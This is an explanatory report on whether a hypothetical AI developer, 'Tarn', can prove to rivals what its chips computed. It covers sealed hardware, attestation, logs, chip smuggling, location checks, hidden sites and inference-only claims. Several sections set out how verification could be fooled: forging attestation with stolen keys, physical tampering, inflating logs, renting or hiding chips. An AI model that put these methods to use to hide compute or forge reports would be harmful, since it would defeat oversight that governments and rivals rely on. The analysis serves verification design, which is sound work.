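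These incentives make the market more likely to supply what protects customers than the complete log that would reassure competitors. A bank that sends its documents to Tarn's Finnish site will pay for sealed hardware and for proof of which model answered, but it has no reason to pay for a complete account of what the Ohio site was training. A car buyer also needs the mileage of only one car, whereas a rival needs to know about every chip Tarn can use.

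IFP thinks companies are unlikely to develop even the hardware on their own, because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and because private firms tend to underinvest in public safety. It proposes a three-year research programme, with public backing and open designs, to produce a mature prototype that industry could take over. The programme would cost about $30 million, which is less than seven hours of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate.

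## How can the evidence be falsified?

Even if a developer has sealed its machines, kept a full training transcript and published an audited log, a rival will still ask how the developer could have faked them. Someone might extract a chip's secret key and sign false reports with it. A genuine chip might run a program that behaves differently from what the verifier expects. A logging system that works correctly might still record false entries. The chip's maker, or a government with power over the maker, might be able to sign any report it likes. A defence against one of these attacks may not stop the others.

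### The suspect runs the building

When a hospital rents a cloud server, confidential computing is meant to keep the cloud company's staff from reading the hospital's patient records. Gloria Z explains that the designers mainly had software attacks in mind, especially by administrators who control the operating system. Cloud customers rely on locked cages and security cameras to stop people from tampering with the machine itself. The cloud company has its own reason to maintain these, since it would lose customers after a break-in.

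Tarn, by contrast, owns the cages and employs the people who watch the cameras. Gloria Z adds that if a state were behind the cheating, it might also have had access to the machines long in advance and have influence over the chipmaker. A dishonest cloud company would break the seal to read the hospital's data, but Tarn already knows everything on its own machines. Breaking the seal could instead let Tarn sign false reports, so the chip's signing key is the secret that matters most to its rival.

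In October 2025, as SecurityWeek reported, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine attestation on the latest Intel and AMD processors, and on the NVIDIA GPUs that rely on them. Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it still considered such physical attacks out of scope. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because it also considered them out of scope. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released firmware fixes from December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access, as an extra precaution, although it considered that flaw out of scope too.

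The two companies' position is reasonable for cloud customers, who can choose a provider with good physical security. It doesn't help Tarn's rival, because the guarantee doesn't cover attacks by the person the rival suspects. *AViD Workshop 2026* therefore calls for enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. It also concludes that a state could probably defeat a scheme that relies mainly on attestation from hardware in its own data centre.

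Gloria Z points out that whoever holds a chip's key can, in principle, sign a valid report of any measurement without having the chip. Tarn would not have to tamper with many machines. A hidden job of 10^24 operations, the strict treaty threshold, would occupy about 97 of Ohio's 20,000 chips for 120 days, the equivalent of 13 of its 2,500 eight-GPU machines. Even if tampering always left visible damage, inspectors would have to examine about 510 machines, a fifth of the site, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 13. For a job ten times larger, they would have to examine only 60.

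### Six reasons for doubt

Baker and colleagues give six reasons to doubt the security features built into AI chips:

- The track record is mixed. Researchers working alone on small budgets have repeatedly defeated the protections of leading companies. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the Trusted Platform Module, the kind of component on which AICert relies, although it had a high security certification.
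- Security practices are poor. Most high-performance chips lack a region that handles security and nothing else, and their makers seldom ask leading outside experts to attack them.
- Security can cost speed, and chipmakers have commercial reasons to choose speed and an early release.
- The verifier may distrust the companies that designed and manufactured the chip.
- The verifier may distrust whoever controls the chip's surroundings, which in this case is Tarn.
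- Chipmakers usually can't repair hardware after manufacture. They can fix some flaws in firmware, but others might require the replacement of millions of expensive chips.

Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Intel (2026) has since published figures for 2023 to 2025. It counts 31 flaws in its own confidential computing firmware and 55 in AMD's (the match with the 2024 total is a coincidence), plus 12 in its own root-of-trust firmware and 85 in AMD's.

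Intel published this comparison to make a competitor look bad, and the totals are a poor guide to which chip is safer because a company that searches harder finds more flaws. AMD itself found 72 of the 85, and 2023 was the first full year in which it reported the flaws it had found. The flaws that outsiders found are more worrying for Tarn's rival. Outsiders found 37 across both companies, or about one a month, and Tarn could hire people with the same skills who would not publish their findings.

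Intel does better than Baker and colleagues' second complaint suggests. Google spent nine months examining Intel's latest sealed virtual machines before their release, and Microsoft later tested 29 possible lines of attack. The complaint fits NVIDIA better, because Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that it had no programme to pay outsiders who report flaws.

Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that some track records have improved, and they give the iPhone as an example. In the early and middle 2010s, iPhone owners commonly bypassed Apple's restrictions on what software their phones could run. By 2024, publicly known methods worked only on phones that had not been updated for several years. Like Tarn, an iPhone owner wants the device to do something its maker forbids and can keep it for as long as the attempt takes. Apple's success is therefore evidence that a maker can secure a device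 against its owner. But most of those owners were hobbyists, while Tarn could spend millions and would keep any new method secret.

Updates also help a cloud customer more than they help Tarn's rival. When AMD or Intel fixes a flaw, the hospital installs the update and its data is safer from then on, but the rival wants evidence about the past. If Tarn's machines signed their reports between January and April, and the maker announced a flaw in that firmware in May, nobody could collect those reports again with the corrected version. The rival would have to guess whether Tarn had known about the flaw and used it. AMD (2026) announced a batch of such flaws in May 2026, affecting both its security processor and its sealed virtual machines.

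### A valid signature on a misleading report

A report can mislead even when the key is safe and the signature is genuine, because the hash may not cover everything that matters. Settings missing from the launch measurement are one example. Gloria Z adds that a program can be present on a machine without ever running, and that a badly designed method of hashing a model may omit something important, so that two models with very different properties have the same hash even though nobody has broken the hash function.

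The owner may also be able to interfere after launch. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* describes a flaw in some of the company's newer processors that could let someone with administrator rights undermine the integrity of a sealed virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10 for severity and released or scheduled fixes. At Tarn, an engineer could exploit such a flaw on the company's orders, whereas at a cloud company the attacker would be a rogue employee.

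Companies that sell private AI services have to solve many of these problems anyway, which is Gloria Z's main reason for optimism. In Tinfoil's design, for example, the machine first runs a small program that enforces a fixed configuration file, collects the GPUs' reports and adds the results to the signed record. Other designs strip the operating system down to the minimum, which leaves fewer ways to change the software later. A company can also record every release in a public log, which makes it harder to run a doctored version for one customer.

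These remedies work best when anyone can read the code. Tarn wants to keep its training code secret, so its rivals would depend on an auditor's reading of it.

### False entries in an honest log

A log that nobody can alter may still have been wrong when it was written. Measurements from outside instruments may also be wrong if the operator can corrupt the reference recordings they are compared against.

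Tarn would benefit from exaggerating the size of a permitted job in its log. Ohio supplied 57.6 million chip-hours over the four months. If Tarn-3 needed 50 million but Tarn logged 57 million, the unexplained gap would shrink from 13 to 1 percent. The hashes would all still match, and the chips' signatures would be valid. Gloria Z suggests recomputation to catch such exaggerations. If an auditor used the same type of chip to rerun a stretch of training that Tarn had logged at 1,000 chip-hours, the rerun would take only about 877.

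But Tarn could reply that its code had run slowly the first time. The auditor would then need to know how efficiently the job should run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. They also want better tests for code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

False inputs can also arise without anyone lying. Intel's 2026 report describes a flaw in AMD processors that Gregory Price, a Linux engineer at Meta, discovered in 2025. When the hardware ran short of randomness, it could return zeros instead of random numbers and still signal success. A program that made a key from those zeros would have run as intended, but an attacker might have been able to guess the key.

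The best general defence is to compare several independent kinds of evidence. Gloria Z argues that a cheat would then have to keep a false story consistent across all of them. If Tarn exaggerated a job in its log, it would also have to make the power readings and network traffic match, which is harder when outsiders control some of the instruments.

### Who else could sign for the chip?

Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of sealed hardware to accept. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each vouch for their own chips' keys, so any of them could, in principle, certify a key for a chip that does not exist and sign anything with it. Extra safeguards could make such fraud easier to notice, and several parties could share control of the keys, but the verifier would still have to trust someone.

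This power explains why Beijing would hesitate to rely on American-designed keys. Washington might face the same choice if a Chinese developer offered Huawei's signature on its training run. Baker and colleagues include Huawei among the companies that have built or announced versions of confidential computing.

China's cyber regulator met NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with its AI chips, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the chips contained location tracking and that the technology could be shut down remotely.

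In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber, NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber argues that a secret way into a chip would help hackers. He gives the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence.

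The post gives good commercial reasons for NVIDIA not to build a backdoor, but it can't show that none exists. Much like Tarn, NVIDIA had to prove that nothing was hidden, and the government it had to convince had little reason to take its word. The accusation was about tracking and remote shutdown, which would mainly threaten a Chinese owner of the chips, whereas a government checking Tarn's claims would worry about false signatures. But if Beijing believes NVIDIA has hidden one function in its chips, it is unlikely to rely on NVIDIA's key.

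Events in late 2026 have probably made the denial less convincing. Βλαχάκης (2026) reports in *NVIDIA*, on a Greek technology site, that US congressman Bill Foster said NVIDIA had told him privately that it could locate its AI chips. קאהאן (2026) writes in *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an Israeli report, that this contradicted the company's public position and that Washington was promoting a law to require tracking and verification. In December, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* that NVIDIA was requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification tool, to keep advanced chips out of restricted countries.

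The new rule does not prove that NVIDIA's denial was false, because software that an operator knowingly installs is not a secret backdoor. But in 2025 NVIDIA defended tracking features as optional and user-controlled, and this tool is compulsory for some customers. Beijing can now point to an American chipmaker that uses its products to help enforce American export policy.

In *Part III* of the FlexHEG study, which covers international security, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how rival states could come to trust the same hardware. They think an existing commercial design would probably not be secure enough, because chipmakers rush products to market and buyers are bad at judging security. Designers could plant a weakness even in an open design, as people have long speculated the National Security Agency did with two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that states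 could design the hardware together and make each other justify every choice.

States that can't cooperate that closely could each supply a security processor. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had a matching one. Aarne and Petrie give the example of overhead rising from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost, which they don't think would rule out the approach. The two sides would still need an enclosure that both trusted, and might have to put one side's enclosure inside the other's.

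Someone must also check that the manufactured devices match their design. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test and sometimes scan a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

Tarn could do a little of this alone by preferring security chips based on open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which a foreign expert can inspect without anyone's permission. But it could not supply both halves of a paired design.

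### Sixteen GPUs and a red team

Most of the evidence about these weaknesses comes from attacks on single components. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to attack a complete system. Lucid, which develops location checks and power monitoring for AI chips, is installing equipment at a government-funded research institute whose computers do real work. According to Lucid, Amodo's review rates this kind of testing among the least developed parts of the field.

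The first version covers two servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, and tests three claims:

- where the computing takes place, using an identity anchored in the server's hardware
- how the chips are used, by comparing a signed list of jobs with readings from the machines
- which model is loaded, using attestation from the sealed hardware.

Lucid uses three kinds of device so that the system does not depend on a single root of trust. A small controller starts before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs the power readings. A special network card limits and measures the traffic without keeping its contents. A third device inside the cluster compares these signals with the list of jobs and issues a signed receipt linked to the previous one.

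The institute controls the red team, the testers who try to defeat the system, and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. Publication rules agreed before testing begins require the release of negative results. The red team will try to fake attestations and power readings, hide network traffic, and physically tamper with the machines, a kind of attack that Intel and AMD exclude from their guarantees. The results should be more credible than a vendor's tests of its own product, because Lucid can't steer the testers away from a weak point or hide a failure.

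To pass, the system must use the GPUs' power draw to estimate how much computing they do, to within 10 percent. It must also detect any unauthorised move of the GPUs and any network traffic above an agreed limit, and Lucid must fix every serious flaw the testers find. The power target is loose for Tarn's purposes, because the same error in Ohio could hide the work of 2,000 chips, which could reach 10^24 operations in six days.

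Lucid published the plan at the start of an 18-month project, before it had any results. It describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". The system's sixteen GPUs are far fewer than a frontier cluster has, and nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips. Lucid expects to limit and measure the information that leaks through side channels such as timing, but not to eliminate it. Surviving the tests would also be weaker evidence that the system could withstand an attack by a state, which could spend far more than a research institute can. Lucid acknowledges that the equipment cannot cover chips that an operator has never declared.

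## Can a developer prove that it is not training elsewhere?

Suppose that Tarn's seals hold, its transcript is genuine and its auditors find nothing wrong in Ohio or Finland. A rival then knows what 30,000 chips did between January and April. But Tarn might have another 10,000 chips in a building the rival has never heard of, and the evidence would be the same. The rival lacks completeness, the assurance that Tarn has declared all its jobs. More evidence about Ohio can help with completeness at the known sites (subgoal 2.A), but a signature or power reading from Ohio can't show what a machine in an unknown building is doing (2.B).

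### Idle racks, rented chips and hidden buildings

Tarn could hide work on chips that it lists as idle. This is the easiest gap to close, because Tarn has already opened the building to inspectors, who can count the chips and meter their power.

Tarn could also rent chips, or have a partner train a model for it. The work would then take place in another company's data centre and appear in that company's accounts. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of NVIDIA servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Its suppliers needed no export licence because it was not Chinese on paper. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. An inspector who visited only the data centres that Chinese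 developers own could therefore miss much of the compute they use.

A cloud provider can confirm how many hours Tarn bought from it, but not that Tarn's list of providers is complete. A US rule of 16 November bars China from renting large quantities of chips that it is not allowed to buy. Providers must find out who their customers are to follow the rule, so records of Chinese customers may improve.

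A wholly hidden site is harder still to rule out, because there is no landlord or cloud provider to ask. A rival state would also worry about other American developers and the American government, and Tarn could not vouch for them even if it could prove that it had no secret site itself. Aarne and Petrie think it would be very difficult to prove conclusively that a government has no secret data centres, partly because the government may be able to make companies falsify their records.

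### A million chips and a 6 percent error

Consider a much larger company than Tarn, with one million chips comparable to NVIDIA's H100. Suppose its auditors can account for its compute to within 6 percent, the error that Larsen and Dean think a strengthened audit could achieve. That leaves the equivalent of 60,000 chips unexplained. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and training achieves 40 percent of that peak, then in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) they could perform:

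60,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^26 operations

The unexplained chips would pass the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 in about 48 days.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that the whole error hides real work, that all of it goes into one training run, and that the chips have fast enough connections to train together without long breakdowns. If the 6 percent consisted of a few lost minutes on every machine, it would be much less useful for training. Auditors could therefore reduce the concern by showing that the gaps were short and scattered, even if the total stayed at 6 percent.

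To rule out a 90-day run of 10^26 operations under the same assumptions, the auditors could leave no more than about 32,000 chips unexplained, or 3.2 percent. For the strict treaty threshold of 10^24, they could leave only about 320, or 0.03 percent. These percentages shrink as the company grows, and would halve if it had two million chips.

All these percentages apply only to compute that the auditors know about. If the company had a hidden site with another 60,000 chips, the published error would still be 6 percent.

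### What the sales records miss

Tarn can supply invoices, leases and a list of serial numbers, and ask its suppliers to confirm them. An inspector can then look for the chips on the list. If Tarn bought 31,000 chips and the inspector finds 30,000, Tarn has to explain the other 1,000.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census that would do this for the whole industry, starting with chipmakers' records and any government registries. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require them to keep records. Inspectors would visit at random to check that the registered owners still had their chips. Owners would have to dispose of failed chips verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Otherwise some chips would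 disappear through ordinary losses, and a state could hide working chips by claiming they had been lost the same way.

The record of export controls suggests that a census could miss many chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is more than seven and a half times the 60,000 in the example. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and smugglers could divert it at each sale.

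The estimate is very uncertain. Indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum. If half of all smuggling remains undetected, the true total is twice the known amount, but if 90 percent does, it is ten times. Official records also disagree. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace likely routes for restricted chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

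Even the chipmaker may not know where its chips ended up. McGuire writes that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "could not, or would not" tell Congress how many chips had been diverted. NVIDIA reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other NVIDIA customers.

An American developer can buy chips openly, so it has less reason than a Chinese one to use smugglers. But the same resellers and shell companies could supply an American developer that wanted a secret stock. Tarn's invoices cover only purchases in its own name, so a rival would still have to wonder whether it had bought chips under other names.

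### Checking where a chip is

Location verification could show whether registered chips are still where their owners say they are. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares several methods, including in-person or video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and timed signals. CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria.

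With timed signals, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives after one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, since the signal had to travel both ways. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive early.

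In Tavenner's interview, Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers behind the CSET report, says they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. CSET therefore recommends timed signals, with inspections to follow up leads. It concludes that such a system could operate at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help regulators by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings, which have received too little attention.

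IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, was more optimistic about cost. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's preferred system also needs inspectors, so the two assessments cover somewhat different systems.

A stolen key would defeat a location check too, because another machine in the permitted place could use the key to answer the check. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel therefore propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

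Tarn's rival also needs to know much more than a chip's location. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a second-hand account of CSET's work that puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. If that is right, Tarn could move chips from its declared hall in Ohio to a warehouse in the next town without changing the result. The check also can't show who is using a chip, so it would not reveal that Tarn was renting one from somebody else.

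Tarn could volunteer for location checks on its own chips, but a certified third party should run the servers, as CSET recommends, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET also wants one body to remain responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even when the chip changes hands. Only a regulator or the chipmakers could arrange that across the industry.

NVIDIA says its Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. That is less than a quarter of the estimated number of smuggled chips. The company also checks some customers' sites after delivery. Neither measure can locate a chip that no longer appears in any records.

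### Evidence that has to come from outside

A large training site would be hard to hide from satellites or the local electricity company. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 60,000 chips draw 84 megawatts, roughly as much as 70,000 American homes. But adding those chips to a site with a million others would raise its power use by only 6 percent, from 1,400 megawatts. The 320 chips needed for a run of 10^24 operations would draw less than half a megawatt, which a large office building might also use.

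Aarne and Petrie suggest that intelligence agencies look for new buildings with no clear purpose and watch existing industrial sites that somebody could convert. A factory that already uses a lot of power would be good cover. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a weaker supplement to other methods. Tarn can publish its electricity bills for Ohio and Finland, but a rival has to search other places itself or persuade a government to do it.

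Staff could reveal a secret project of any size. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 87 percent if 200 people know, but 18 percent if 20 do. These figures are only a guide because real employees influence one another. Fewer people may need to know about a secret project as AI agents take over more research.

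Tarn can help by letting outsiders interview its staff, releasing them from confidentiality agreements for the interviews and promising not to retaliate. Tarn can't guarantee that its government will offer the same protection, and a foreign rival might suspect that the employees it meets have rehearsed their answers.

Intelligence agencies can work without Tarn's consent. Besides searching for buildings, they could investigate possible front companies and watch for sudden changes in the behaviour of well-known AI researchers. Aarne and Petrie point out that agencies have found undeclared nuclear facilities in the past. According to Baker and colleagues, however, the method is adversarial, its effectiveness is unclear, and other parties find the results hard to verify. A competitor without an intelligence service would have to trust its government's findings, which the government might not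 share.

### Would a secret model eventually appear in public?

Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to learn something about hidden training without finding the site. Developers train expensive models to sell them. If developers verify their training runs, and observers match every publicly available model to one of those runs, then none of the public models came from a secret run. This makes a large secret run less likely if such a run would normally have led to a public model.

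Observers would first have to identify the model behind each public service. Aarne and Petrie think special verification hardware would provide the strongest evidence, with confidential computing as a weaker alternative. Observers could also compare a service's answers with those of a verified model.

The strength of this inference depends on how often developers release the models they train. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Tarn has trained a powerful secret model, and a 90 percent chance that Tarn would release such a model within a year. If the year passes and every public model matches a verified run, the rival should lower its estimate to about 2 percent. If the chance of release were only 30 percent, the estimate would fall only to 15 percent.

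Aarne and Petrie acknowledged in April 2025 that some developers might train models purely for internal use. They expected this to become less likely as training costs rose, because companies would not want to spend so much on something they could not sell. That argument has weakened because leading laboratories now use unreleased models internally, and a model that speeds up AI research can repay its cost by improving the next one. A government project might never release anything. Even a developer that planned to publish its model could use it privately for months first, and during that time rivals could infer very little from the absence of an unexplained public model. That absence is still useful evidence against a secret commercial product, but rivals have more reason to fear a secret research tool.

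Tarn could also list its internal models and let an auditor match them to verified runs. The auditor would then have to confirm that the list was complete.

A published model can also reveal undeclared hardware. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) examined the public weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Researchers recovered traces of the random numbers used to initialize the weights, then searched for the hardware and settings that would produce them. Six models released since April matched NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts from export to China. The match shows how the initial weights were created, and it supports, but does not prove, the conclusion that the models were also trained on Blackwell chips. The method requires published weights,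 so a developer that wants to hide its chips now has another reason to keep its model private.

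## Can records of computation show that training is benign?

If Tarn's rival somehow found every chip Tarn could use and obtained an honest record of every job, it would know what Tarn had computed. It would still have to judge whether the work was benign, and chips don't record what anyone plans to do with a model.

### A cake recipe and a break-in

In the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. If it gives the correct token a probability of p, the training program calculates a penalty of −ln p, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For p = 0.25 the loss is 1.39, whether the text is a cake recipe or code for breaking into a bank's computers.

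The data and code show more. A rival would struggle to think of an innocent reason for a dataset about the controls of its own power grid, or for a training program that rewarded a model for entering computers undetected. But the absence of such data or code would be much weaker evidence of innocence. Aarne and Petrie point out that malice usually lies in how people use a result. Their example is the search for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a defender can repair or an attacker can use to break in. If Tarn-3 were good at finding flaws, the rival could read all the code, data and test scores without learning which use Tarn had in mind. It would learn more from whether Tarn reported the flaws to the software's makers, but no chip records that.

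In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board listed properties that a verifier could check then or in the near future. The list covered the amount of compute and its division between training and inference, the location of the chips, the origin of the training data, and compliance with safety evaluations, but not the purpose of the computation.

### Five narrower claims

Tarn therefore has to replace "benign" with something that an auditor can check. It has several options:

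- Total compute stayed below a limit. This would reassure a rival that fears a sudden leap in general ability, which has usually required very large runs. It leaves open what the model learned, and a small model built for one harmful task could stay far below the limit.
- The training data excluded named material, such as pathogen sequences. A rival with one specific fear would know that the model had not studied that material directly. The model might still have picked up related skills from permitted text.
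- The model passed specified tests. Baker and colleagues give the example of testing how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, and requiring the developer to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale release. Such a test can catch a dangerous skill wherever the model learned it, but it leaves open every skill that nobody tested.
- The chips ran only approved models. *A system overview* describes evidence for a version of this claim that also covers the software around the model and excludes forbidden uses. The rival would know that Tarn was not secretly operating a stronger model on those chips. It would still have trouble telling a defensive search for vulnerabilities from an offensive one.
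- The chips did no training at all. The rival would know that they were not adjusting the weights of Tarn's next model, but not what the existing models were doing.

Test results are more reassuring for a weak model than for a strong one. If Tarn-3 cannot do something dangerous even with expert help, Tarn's rivals have good reason to relax. If it can, Tarn has to argue that it won't, and Westover (2026) says in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows how to make a compelling argument of this kind, even in theory. Westover expects that auditors will resort to unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue, and that companies will carry on dangerously with the auditors' approval.

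Fine-tuning after the audit can also make the first three claims untrue. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Fine-tuning a model with 405 billion weights on 10 million tokens would therefore take about 2.4 × 10^19 operations, roughly one 41,000th of the strict treaty threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, that would use about 17 of Ohio's 57.6 million chip-hours, too few for an audit of Tarn's totals to detect.

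Aarne and Petrie make the same point about tampering. A developer would have to compromise a large number of chips to break rules on large-scale development, but only a few to break rules on fine-tuning or deployment. Taking a powerful model out of the monitored system might require compromising only one device. A true statement about how Tarn trained Tarn-3 therefore gives a rival little protection against whoever holds the weights next.

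### Why start with "inference only"?

The claim that chips do no training has interested verification designers most. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out "Plan A", a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Lui, its verification plan would establish inference-only checks first and verified training later.

This order has practical advantages. If the rule forbids all training, nobody has to decide whether a particular run is dangerous. Inference is also easier to rerun than training. A commenter on the online version of *A system overview* considers verifying inference and verifying training very different problems, and suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

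Starting with inference could also give governments more time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes several measures against covert training, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that new weights do not survive. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that worked around these measures, if they could do it at all. Since the measures might take about a year to put in place, governments could have two years to develop something better. But the guess assumes that AI does not rapidly speed up the research, and Claude already leads a sizeable share of the research at Anthropic.

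Most of this reasoning assumes that everyone has agreed to stop training. David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and sees verification tools as the way to turn them back on. Tarn's case differs because it is still training in Ohio. It could claim "inference only" for Finland, but its rivals are less worried about Finland anyway.

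In a piece published on 1 December, Lui objects to putting all or most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification, but does not call the approach useless or recommend going straight to training verification. Inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause, while checks on training would let some training continue.

Lui's warning applies even more strongly to a developer acting alone. If Tarn promised to do only inference everywhere, it would have to stop improving its models while its competitors kept improving theirs. If engineers had built tools to verify only inference, Tarn would have no good way to show that a training run had stayed within limits.

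A site that runs only inference may still help build the next model. Larsen and Dean count a company's own coding agents as "internal inference". Thousands of copies of an approved model could spend months designing a successor for Tarn to train at another site or at a later date.

### When answers become training data

Reinforcement learning makes the line between inference and training harder to draw. The model makes many attempts at a task, known as rollouts, and a program scores them. Suppose Tarn-3 tries a coding problem eight times and three attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.375. A simple version of the method subtracts this average from each score, so each success counts for 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each failure for 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. Training then adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

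Only that last adjustment is training in the narrow sense. Writing the eight attempts is ordinary inference. If a customer had asked for the program, Tarn might have produced the same eight and sent back one that passed. The chips would do the same work in both cases until Tarn either discarded the other seven or used all eight to change the model.

NVIDIA (2026) describes inference as driving reinforcement learning. Lambert (2026) says in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than the initial training on text, and that much of that compute is inference for rollouts. The initial training of a model called Beam used 6,144 chips for under four weeks. Reinforcement learning then used 10,500 chips of the same type for four weeks, which was at least 63 percent of the chip time in the two stages, and produced more than 100 million rollouts.

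Lambert does not say how much of Beam's reinforcement learning was inference. If it was 80 percent, rollouts would make up about half of the two stages' combined chip time. Beam's developer could then truthfully report that about half of this computing was inference, although all of it went into building the model. This example supports what *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues, that aggregates such as total training operations, or the split between training and inference, reveal too little to protect against covert development.

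The two kinds of work can also run on different chips at the same time. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the weights, instead of taking turns. Training steps ran 2.4 times as fast in the paper's tests. The rollouts come from an older version of the model, 2 or 8 updates behind for mathematics and 64 behind for tasks that use software tools. A chip in such a system could do only inference for an entire training run.

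Limiting the claim to inference from approved models helps because chips that generate rollouts need new weights as the model improves, and a verifier could notice the change. But the outputs of an unchanging model can still be used to train a different one, as with the customer traffic that Larsen and Dean count towards capabilities. To rely on a claim of "inference only", a rival would have to know which model produced the outputs and where they went.

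### Capabilities research and everything else

Larsen and Dean's disclosure scheme sorts jobs by what they help to achieve, so internal inference, including rollouts, counts as capabilities work whenever it serves such work. The category clearly includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and training more capable models, but Larsen and Dean concede that there are many edge cases.

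Safety work can be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. The same coding agent might repair a safety monitor and then speed up a training program. An evaluation that reveals a dangerous weakness may also help engineers decide what to improve next. Larsen and Dean think the exact boundary matters little, provided that a company cannot use its exempt research compute to greatly improve its models.

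*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) attempts a fuller definition. Westover and Sheffield want a limit on capabilities work to slow AI progress even when companies relabel their projects to escape it, and they want reasonable experts to agree on how to classify most jobs. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these requirements. They exempt some work anyway, so that companies can spend their remaining compute on safety and outsiders keep access to the models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. If the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development prove too hard to judge, they suggest removing one or both.

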